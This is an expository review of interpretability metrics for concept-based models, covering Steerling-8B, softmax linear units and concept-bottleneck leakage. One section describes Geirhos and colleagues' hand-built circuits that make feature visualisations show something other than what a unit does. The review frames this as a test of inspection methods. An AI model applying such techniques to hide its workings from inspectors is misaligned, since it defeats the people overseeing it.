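The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the named units, which the paper calls known concepts. Each has an activity between 0 and 1 and a learned direction of 4,096 numbers, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the directions weighted by activity. The second part, $\hat{u}$, comes in the same way from 101,196 "unknown concepts", which have no labels and can represent anything useful. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, it splits in the same way:

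$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{T} W_y + \hat{u}^{T} W_y + \varepsilon^{T} W_y$$

The first term is a sum with one number per known concept, so a person can see how much each concept raised or lowered the logit. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token.

The split is exact whatever the concepts mean, because the residual is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the parts always add up to $h$. Replacing every known direction with a random one would change the residual, but the parts would still sum to $h$. For the same reason, the module leaves the model's output unchanged in normal use.

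Training gives the concepts a larger role than this suggests. The training procedure randomly drops out the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it. For part of the run, the procedure also often replaces $\hat{k}$ with the value the correct labels would give (teacher forcing). The network therefore has to learn to use the concept directions to help predict tokens.

The labels come from other models. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tagged 44 million short passages. The researchers grouped the tags into clusters, and Mistral named each cluster. After merging duplicates, they trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to all 11 billion passages of the training text. When Mistral rated these assignments on held-out passages from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

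### The scores and the losses behind them

| Score | What it measures | Relation to training | Value for the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether known concepts are detected in new text | A training loss | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between the known and unknown parts | A training loss | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | The share of logits not left to the residual | Pushed up by the reconstruction loss | 0.876 |
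| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether a concept's direction favours tokens that fit its name | No direct loss in the main run | 3.77 |

Concept loss compares the activity of the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the loss asks whether the concept fired on at least one hidden token in it:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Here $k_{c,t}$ is the activity of concept $c$ at token $t$. If a concept has activity 0.5 at one hidden token, 0.2 at another and 0 elsewhere, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The loss penalises the gap between this probability and the label, averaged over all 33,732 concepts.

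The rounded loss of 0.002 cannot establish how well Steerling detects concepts, because almost all concepts are absent from any given passage and even a predictor that ignores the text can have a low loss. The labelling model assigned about 8.3 concepts per passage in a held-out sample. At that rate, a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. This baseline is only approximate, because the sample had more rare concepts than ordinary text.

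Independence loss measures linear relationships between the numbers in $\hat{k}$ and those in $\hat{u}$, but it also depends on their size. Halving every number in $\hat{u}$ would cut the loss to a quarter without making the two parts any less closely related. The loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in a second stage of training, then rose to 2.863 when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The conversational version therefore has the most overlap, although instruction training also used this loss.

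### Why unlabelled concepts count as explained

Concept contribution adds up the sizes of the known and unknown terms and divides by the total size of all three:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k}^{T}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{T}W_y|}{|\hat{k}^{T}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{T}W_y| + |\varepsilon^{T}W_y|}$$

Suppose three models complete "The capital of France is", and their logits for "Paris" split as follows.

| Model | Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
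|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| C | 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

All three models have almost exactly the same score as Steerling. In model A, named concepts supply three quarters of the logit, so a person could read most of the reason for the answer from them. In model B, they supply one eighth. In model C, the known and unknown terms cancel out, so the logit equals the residual, which is the only part counted as unexplained in the score.

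The paper reports only the combined figure of 0.876, so it is unclear whether Steerling is more like A or B. The formula already requires calculating the known term separately, so reporting its share would have taken little extra work.

The reconstruction loss makes this omission more serious because it trains the unknown concepts to reproduce everything in $h$ that the correctly labelled known concepts leave out. If the unknown concepts did this perfectly and the known concepts matched their labels, the residual would be zero and the contribution would be 1, even if the known concepts had almost no effect on the logits.

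An experiment on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, shows this happening in part. Steerling stores the directions of its unknown concepts in a compressed form to save memory. Removing the compression gave these unlabelled units more capacity and raised the smaller model's concept contribution, an interpretability score, from 0.80 to about 0.90. Its known concept alignment stayed the same, so the named units had not improved.

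The researchers also tried removing the residual. This made concept contribution 1.0 "by construction", in their words, and they did not count it as an improvement. It also made the model worse at language. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so they kept the residual. In its code release, Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term", but it accounts for about 12% of the total size of the terms in Steerling's logits.

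### The score without a loss of its own

Known concept alignment is the most independent of the four scores. The researchers take a concept's direction, find the tokens whose logits it would raise most, and ask Mistral to rate how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. For "academic publishers", the instructions list "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" as relevant. A rating of 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off topic, and 4 means that most fit. Steerling's average of 3.77 is therefore decent, though some tokens are still off topic.

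They included this score to test whether the design also makes concepts interpretable at the token level, which they had not directly optimised. This is a sensible precaution, because concept loss requires a unit to fire on the right passages but does not constrain which tokens the unit then favours.

Training still pushes the directions to match their names. Under teacher forcing, the direction for "academic publishers" contributes to the prediction whenever a passage has that label, so the model predicts hidden tokens better if the direction favours words common in such passages. In the smaller model, alignment reached about 3.7 when teacher forcing continued half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when teacher forcing was gradually phased out. The model's language ability was the same in both cases.

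Guide Labs used this result to choose the setting for the 8B model, so the score influenced the design even though it was not a loss. Choosing between two settings is a milder form of selection than deleting thousands of low-scoring units. A larger concern is that Mistral supplied the tags behind the concepts, named the concepts and graded the alignment, so its errors could go unnoticed, as CLIP's could in the CB-SAE.

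The score also describes what a concept would do if it were active. A concept that is never active can have a perfect alignment score, because the score depends only on the model's weights.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

To see how the scores change with scale, the researchers trained many smaller models with the same concepts. They fitted a curve to each score, $m$, as a function of the computing power used in training, $C$:

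$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

The score approaches a limit $e$ as $C$ grows, and $A$ and $\beta$ determine how far from $e$ it starts and how quickly it approaches. A second fitted version treats the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. The table compares the predictions for the 8B model with its measured scores.

| Score | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from parameters and text | Measured |
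|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

All four scores improved with computing power among the smaller models, both in blank-filling models like Steerling and in ordinary ones that predict the next token. Computing power alone explained 50% to 75% of the variation, and the separate version explained 62% to 94%. The paper highlights that independence loss was better than its first prediction. However, it was much worse than the second prediction, which comes from the better-fitting curve.

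The extrapolation is also long, because the fits for models with concepts cover a 31-fold range of computing power and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest model in that range. The concept module made up about 89% of the parameters at the small end of the range, compared with 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage in predicting text, and it may have lowered their interpretability scores too.

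The alignment score provides the weakest evidence of continued improvement. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already reached about 3.7 after at most 30 billion tokens. Steerling's score peaked near 4 in the first third of its main run, then fell to 3.73 by the end of 1.2 trillion tokens. In the first fit, the score levels off at 3.92 as computing power increases.

The evidence in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* supports the claim that the four scores improved across a range of small models. Guide Labs' summary of the paper makes a broader claim, that the model "becomes easier for humans to understand as it grows". However, none of the scores involves people, and the paper includes no test in which people predict or explain the behaviour of models of different sizes.

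The capability results are more straightforward. Building concepts into Steerling did not prevent it from learning. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged 48.2% to 67.3%.

### Good scores on a model that steered badly

A model with a direction for each concept should be easy to steer. The researchers add a concept's direction to the model's internal activity at every blank, at a chosen layer and every later one. This should activate the matching unit in the concept module and make the text more about that concept.

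They tested this at the end of the main run on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated each generated text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and again for fluency and coherence. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. The last row shows the model after the second stage of training.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
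|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered.

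The interpretability scores barely reflected this problem. Concept contribution was 0.851 and alignment was 3.73 at this point, only slightly below their later values of 0.876 and 3.77. Neither score measures what happens when a steering direction is added at an earlier layer. The exact split of the logits applies only to the last step, but a steering direction must pass through several layers that can weaken or change it.

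Guide Labs traced the failure to the absence of steering operations in training. The model had never seen an injected concept direction and had not learned how to respond to one. In the second stage, the researchers therefore added four short phases of steering practice, using text in which individual tokens had concept labels. These phases introduced two new losses:

$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\,\text{average of } \log k_{c,t} \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\,\text{average of } \log P_t(\mathcal{T}_c)$$

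The averages cover the positions $t$ where training injects concept $c$. The first loss falls as the concept's unit becomes more active there. In the second, $\mathcal{T}_c$ is a list of tokens unusually common in passages about the concept, and $P_t(\mathcal{T}_c)$ is the total probability the model assigns to them. This loss rewards the model for predicting these tokens when the concept is injected.

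In a shorter test run, the researchers compared the second stage with and without steering practice. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without practice and to 1.244 with it. Quality rose from 0.972 to 0.989 without practice and to 1.139 with it. The practice mainly made steered text more fluent. Because ordinary training produced most of the gain in concept expression, the results only partly fit the explanation that the model had lacked practice.

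The final model's combined score of 1.148 was slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the earlier version. Prompting the final model would be the fairer comparison, but the paper gives no result for it.

By then, the model had also been trained for the steering score. The losses used the same kind of injection as the test and rewarded typical concept words, which a judge is likely to recognise as the concept. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the topic of a text. But the score is weaker evidence than it was before this training that the model uses its concepts in the same way when nobody injects them. The paper does not describe withholding any concepts from the steering phases. Testing on withheld concepts would show whether the model had learned to respond to concept directions in general.

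The express loss also brings training closer to what known concept alignment measures, because both concern the tokens that a concept promotes. Alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over the second stage, so any inflation from this loss appears to have been small.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason to test steering directly. The hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions, so adding more of a direction adds more of the concept. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. Steerling enforces the hypothesis only at its last step, so steering its earlier layers more strongly could still produce a different behavior instead of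 more of the same concept.

### A human study of the concept names

The researchers ran a study to check whether people recognise the concepts that Mistral had named. For each concept, they listed the words that were most overrepresented in passages with that label:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 1% of the text about a concept and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100.

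In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. The average rating across 303 responses was 3.52. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and called 17% incoherent or noisy.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

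| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

When the researchers compared the library's name for a concept with one written by a person, the library's name came out ahead with a probability of 0.62. Its advantage was smaller for lists that people had found incoherent in the first phase, which suggests that Mistral was naming real patterns. The wrong answers were names of other concepts, so the study is a weaker test of whether a name is too broad.

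This is good evidence for the labels, at least for the concepts sampled, but it does not test Steerling. The word lists came from labelled text and did not depend on the model's activity, so the results would have been the same if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling.

The paper presents the study as evidence that its descriptions meet one of its conditions for interpretability, that each description accurately states what its variable encodes, but testing this would require showing people when a unit fires or which tokens it promotes. The paper also cites the study to support using Mistral to grade alignment, but nobody rated the tokens that Mistral had graded. Human ratings of even a hundred of those token lists would be more direct evidence than the comparison of names.

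### Tests and criticism from outside Guide Labs

Soon after the release, a forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), objected that training units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design rules out a complete lack of effect, since changing a concept's activity while holding the residual fixed changes the logits. But the objection still applies to the size of the effect, because the published scores do not separate the known concepts from the unknown ones. The code release also omits training code, so outsiders cannot easily retrain the model without one of its losses.

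*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling's concepts could correct medical mistakes. The model read 400 short patient cases and flagged 51 of the 144 that described a hazard needing action. The researchers then chose the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard and set their activity to fixed values.

Basu and colleagues tested steering on 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. Steerling had missed 85 of these hazards and caught 47. When the hazard concepts were set to zero, the model caught 17 of the hazards it had missed but missed 25 it had caught. When random concepts were set to zero, it caught 26 it had missed and missed 29 it had caught. Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two interventions and concluded that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's internal activity.

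The most likely explanation, though, is that the model's answers varied from run to run, since the baseline settings included random sampling. Setting random concepts to zero should have changed almost nothing, because 99.92% of concept activities were below 0.01, yet it reversed 62% of the correct detections. If each answer were independently random, with the original 36% chance of flagging a hazard, about 36% of the misses would be corrected and 64% of the detections lost. The actual figures for random concepts were 31% and 62%.

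Steerling also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, flagging 35% of the former and 30% of the latter, so there may have been little medical judgement for the concepts to correct. With 33,732 concepts, 0.08% is about 27 active at once, which is roughly what one would expect when few topics are present, so the low activity doesn't count against the design. Basu and colleagues describe all these concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the library is medical.

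The study also overwrote activity inside the concept module, whereas Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to directions added at earlier layers. It therefore doesn't establish whether changing Steerling's concepts can correct its mistakes. A better test would use a task the model does well and ask each question several times without intervening, to measure how much the answers vary.

### Other language models with built-in concepts

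*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. The paper diagrams the model's calculations in about 30 lines of code, which makes the design easier to reproduce but doesn't test the model's concepts.

Models of this kind are still rare. The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) says researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's basic structure. It argues that models should represent concepts explicitly, instead of leaving researchers to look for them after training.

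An earlier example is CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a concept bottleneck with a second, unlabelled channel, much like Steerling's known and unknown concepts. Its concept sets are far smaller than Steerling's and suited to particular tasks, such as the categories of world, sport, business and technology news. CB-LLM uses adversarial training to keep the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled channel. One part of the system is trained to detect them there, while the rest learns to prevent that detection. A score based on the same detector would be close to a training loss, so training a new detector afterwards would be a fairer check.

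PRISM, a 2026 design that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* discusses as related work, builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A person can inspect those examples and decide what they have in common. PRISM's training uses no concept names, so asking people to name a prototype and then predict when it will be active would be a more independent test than scoring Steerling's units against the labels used to train them.

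## Where information goes when units are made cleaner

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and wheels, and training changes it to respond only to dogs. Its concept-alignment score rises, and the unit has become easier to understand. But the network still has to recognise wheels, and it may now do so through faint activity in fifty other units that nobody scores. The score is accurate for the dog unit but would be misleading as a measure of how much of the network we understand.

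### Softmax linear units

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to give transformers, the usual type of language model, more units that each respond to only one thing. At the time, researchers could make little sense of the units in a transformer's feedforward layers because many responded to several unrelated things. One suspected cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

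In an ordinary transformer, each unit's value passes through a simple function that ignores the other units. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with one that makes the units compete, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$ before the function, and the fraction is the unit's share of a total over the whole layer, so the shares add up to 1. A unit much stronger than the rest keeps nearly all of its value, while units of similar strength each keep only part of theirs. In a layer of four units, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own unit therefore loses about 5% of its size, and one spread evenly over four units loses 75%. This pushes training toward putting each feature on a single unit.

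Models with SoLU alone predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average value and divides by its standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones of nearly the same size, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

### How people rated the units

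Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes and drew 60 units at random from each model. Some members of the team rated the units without knowing which model each came from. For each unit, a rater spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the responses highlighted by strength. The rater marked the unit interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest responses.

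In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. With 240 units in each group, that gap is far too large to be chance. In the 64-layer models the shares were 33% and 42%, or 20 and 25 units out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise. They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. Its share was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

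The raters saw each unit's activity after SoLU had shrunk the weak responses but before normalisation. One of the three raters found a much larger gain than the others, from about 20% to 60% instead of 40% to 60%. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that this rater was less willing to ignore small activations. That would be consistent with part of the gain coming from weak responses becoming less visible, though the evidence comes from only one rater.

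### What the normalisation let through

Layer normalisation can undo the shrinking. In this hypothetical layer of four units, one feature is spread over the second and third units, while the first unit represents a different feature and nothing else.

| Before SoLU | After SoLU, as raters saw it | After normalisation, as later layers receive it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.05, 0.05, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
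| (6, 2, 2, 0) | (5.77, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.59) |

In the first row, a rater would probably dismiss values of 0.05 as noise, but normalisation scales the pattern up to full size. In the second row, the strong first unit makes the pattern hard to detect after normalisation, because the two middle units end up almost equal to the fourth. A spread-out feature can therefore remain visible after normalisation whenever no single unit is strongly active.

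Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this route, so they looked at examples from the whole range of activity. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, the weak responses were much more often unrelated to either word. The check was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one unit. The recovery of the lost performance also supports their suspicion, because it came when spread-out features could pass through again, although normalisation may also help training for other reasons.

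"Softmax Linear Units" concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to study and probably others harder to find than in an ordinary model. The researchers still considered it an improvement because they could understand many units in early layers where they had previously made almost no progress.

After publication, Elhage and colleagues, who had designed the ratings, added a note that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". The examples that activate a unit most strongly show only whether it is monosemantic when it is very active. They had hoped that this would be a good guide to the rest of the unit's activity, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when researchers optimise for clean responses at high activity. Anthropic's later work on SAEs examines units over their full range of activity instead.

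### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticises the ratings on more general grounds. He argues that measuring how easily people form hypotheses about a unit treats those hypotheses as conclusions. It also favours methods that find simple mechanisms, which may not be the ones that matter for safety, and encourages researchers to show their best examples. Before accepting an interpretation, Casper would want someone to do something useful with it, such as predicting what changes when the unit is switched off.

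Elhage and colleagues partly answer this objection. They said they were measuring only whether a unit suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance, and they warned that some of those interpretations would be wrong. Random selection and blinding also protect the comparison from cherry-picking. Quick hypotheses save time if someone tests them.

A few hypotheses about what units respond to were tested against the units' output weights. In a one-layer model, these weights show directly which tokens a unit makes more likely. One unit seemed to respond to base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights could have contradicted this hypothesis, but they favoured fragments of random mixed-case strings and disfavoured common English words. However, the tested units were selected ones from the smallest model, and there was no comparable test of an ordinary model's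 units.

Casper's objection therefore holds against anyone who takes 60% as the share of units that people understand. It is weaker if 60% is read as the share worth investigating further. Neither reading covers the features that pass through at low activity, because even a correct explanation of a unit's strong responses leaves them out.

### Concept units that leak the answer

The scored units can also carry information that their scores don't measure. A concept bottleneck should let a person trace the answer to concepts such as "bone spurs". But a concept unit usually outputs a number such as 0.83, and concept accuracy depends only on whether that number falls on the right side of 0.5. The exact value can give the next layer information that the concept's label does not contain, an effect researchers call leakage.

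How much a model leaks depends partly on how its two halves learn. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three training methods. In joint training, the halves learn together, so errors in the final answer also shape the concept units. In sequential training, the concept units learn first, and the second half learns from their outputs. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels.

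Leakage can also occur in sequential training, where the concept units are not trained to help with the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a task to which the concepts were irrelevant. A sequentially trained model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were always "no". The model was right 69% of the time, whereas guessing, the best possible with the true labels, would have been right 50% of the time.

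The concept units had learned nothing about odd and even numbers, but their outputs varied with the shape of the digit. One digit might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and another 0.001. Both mean "no", but the first digit looks more like a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that these values correlated with the main direction in which the pictures varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that this direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

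In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured leakage under joint training on knee X-rays. They trained each model to predict a standard grade of arthritis severity using only one of ten clinical concepts. The table gives the typical error in the grade.

| What the prediction uses | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
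| The true concept labels | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, one concept predicted almost as well as ten. For the tenth concept, the true label gave an error of 0.80, while the jointly trained unit gave 0.44. A doctor who read that unit as a single clinical sign would badly misunderstand the prediction, because most of the unit's usefulness came from other information.

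### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned this comparison into a score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL):

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I(\hat c_i, y)$ is how much the unit's value reveals about the answer $y$, $I(c_i, y)$ is how much the true label reveals, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. If knowing the unit's value removes 50% of that uncertainty and knowing the true label removes 20%, the CTL is 0.3.

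They also trained pairs of models that were indistinguishable on ordinary scores. In one pair, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy. They then replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true ones and compared its task accuracy with that of a second half trained on true concepts. One model matched it and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The only listed difference between the two was that the concept loss had a tenth as much weight in training the model that fell short.

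Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the impurity score that had ranked concept whitening poorly, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The impurity score was also well above zero for hard bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept. These findings weaken the earlier result on concept whitening, but Mahinpei and colleagues had separately found a similar problem. They could predict any of three digit concepts from any of a whitened layer's axes, even though the layer met the method's own purity criteria. One reason is that those criteria reduce each unit's activity to a single summary value, whereas later layers receive all of it.

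The size of the problem is clearest when the concept list is too short for the task. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six bottlenecks on PartImageNet, which has 40 labelled parts for 158 object classes. Three were hard bottlenecks, and three were soft ones, which pass on graded values.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true concepts | – | about 12% |
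| Hard bottlenecks | 98% | 9% to 10% |
| Soft bottlenecks | 98% to 99% | 71% to 75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

The soft models could not have gone from 12% to over 70% accuracy by using the labelled parts, so most of their accuracy came from other information in the concept layer. Concept accuracy does not reveal this, since it is practically the same for both kinds of model.

CTL scores one unit at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of units reveals. It can also miss information that bypasses the concepts altogether. In a comparison of four designs, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for one called ECBM. ECBM looks almost free of leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

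### Removing leakage, or living with it

Passing on only a yes or no closes off the graded values, but at 9% accuracy few people would want the model. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for a middle way. Ordinary training requires a unit to contain all the information about its concept, but does not forbid it from containing more. They add a loss that penalises anything more. For a yes-or-no concept it is, up to a constant factor,

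$$L_{\text{extra}} = \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A unit that takes only these two values cannot say how much a digit looks like a 4. They also add random noise to the units, which blurs small differences.

The method did not remove leakage in Alshami and colleagues' test. It is one of the three soft models in the table, and its task accuracy of 72% was still about six times what is possible from the true concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the others. A heavier penalty might have worked better, but adding a loss against leakage evidently does not guarantee that leakage is removed.

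*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports more success with a related penalty on how much the concept layer retains about the image. Leakage, measured with the impurity score and a companion score, fell sharply across six kinds of bottleneck, and task accuracy rose. But Parisini and colleagues found that the companion score was also very high for hard bottlenecks and seemed to move in the opposite direction to leakage. The 2026 paper's tests of what happens when people correct concepts are therefore better evidence than its leakage scores.

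Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disputes the goal of removing leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided the model stays accurate and improves when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training the model to answer well when all its concepts are replaced by their true values.

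Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that this is not enough. People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can worsen the predictions made by the second half of the model. They trained models on bird photographs with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the recommended training, 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the average loss above its level with no corrections. Adding a loss term that penalises such increases cut this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

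The new loss trains for nearly the same quantity that the test measures, but that quantity is the goal for users who want to correct the model. The loss would not help someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, because the leaked information is still unlabeled.

### A network built to mislead

SoLU models and concept bottlenecks displaced information without anyone intending it, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did so deliberately in *Don't trust your eyes* to test feature visualisation. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the picture step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. People then look at the picture to see what the unit responds to.

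They built a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. It combines an existing feather unit $F$, an existing donut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. The circuit amounts to

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

where $k$ is a large number, say 100. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the donut term is pushed below zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic picture, $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. Adding such circuits to every unit in the last layer of an image classifier lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

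A second method, from Geirhos and colleagues, needed no classifier. It added units that stay inactive on ordinary images but respond to the unusually strong patterns that visualisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

These experiments show that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how it handles ordinary images. A clear visualisation therefore doesn't prove what a unit does unless we know more about the network. The experiments do not show that ordinary training produces such circuits, because the researchers designed the wiring by hand and trained the classifier for this purpose. They say that the scenario "may rarely be plausible". In unmodified networks, they also found that visualisations and natural images activate largely different paths. This is a reason to doubt visualisations in general,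 but not evidence that anything has been hidden in a network.

If a model were trained against a visualisation-based score, the loss would reward any change that improved the pictures, so the pictures could become deceptive without anyone designing the deception. SoLU's normalisation is a mild precedent, since ordinary training seems to have produced models that pass information through it, though nobody designed them to.

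### Checks for displaced information

If training is supposed to have put "wheel" on one unit, the most direct check is to remove that unit and train a small model to predict wheels from the rest of the layer. Mahinpei and colleagues ran a similar test using three unrelated concepts and a task of predicting whether at least two were present. They gave a jointly trained model units for only two of the concepts. Each of those units could predict the third concept with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a spare unit with no assigned concept did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably represent the missing concept.

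Interpreting information about wheels found in a car unit requires two comparisons. The first is with the true car labels. Wheels usually appear with cars, so a car unit should contain some information about wheels, and the labels show how much. The second is with an ordinary network, which also spreads concepts over many units, so only an increase relative to that network suggests that the training moved something. Leavitt and Morcos made a check of this kind when they trained against selective units and then looked for selectivity in mixtures of units. Even with such checks, finding a concept in a layer does not prove that the network uses it there.

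A second check is to sample a unit's responses at every level of activity, using the values that later layers receive. In a SoLU model, researchers could also set all small values to zero before the normalisation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If its predictions hardly changed, the small values would matter little. If they became much worse, the raters would have seen only part of what the model uses.

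The third check measures how much of the output depends on the scored units. Alshami and colleagues ranked concepts by how much the correct answer's score fell without them, then deleted them in that order. On bird photographs, hard bottlenecks lost accuracy fastest. A design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one lost accuracy slowest, which suggests that it spreads the evidence widely.

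Deleting concepts one by one reveals little about information that bypasses them, such as through Steerling-8B's residual and unknown concepts. To measure that information, researchers have to delete all the scored units together and see how much accuracy remains. If ECBM, which has a near-zero leakage score, really predicts from the image, it should keep most of its accuracy in this test.

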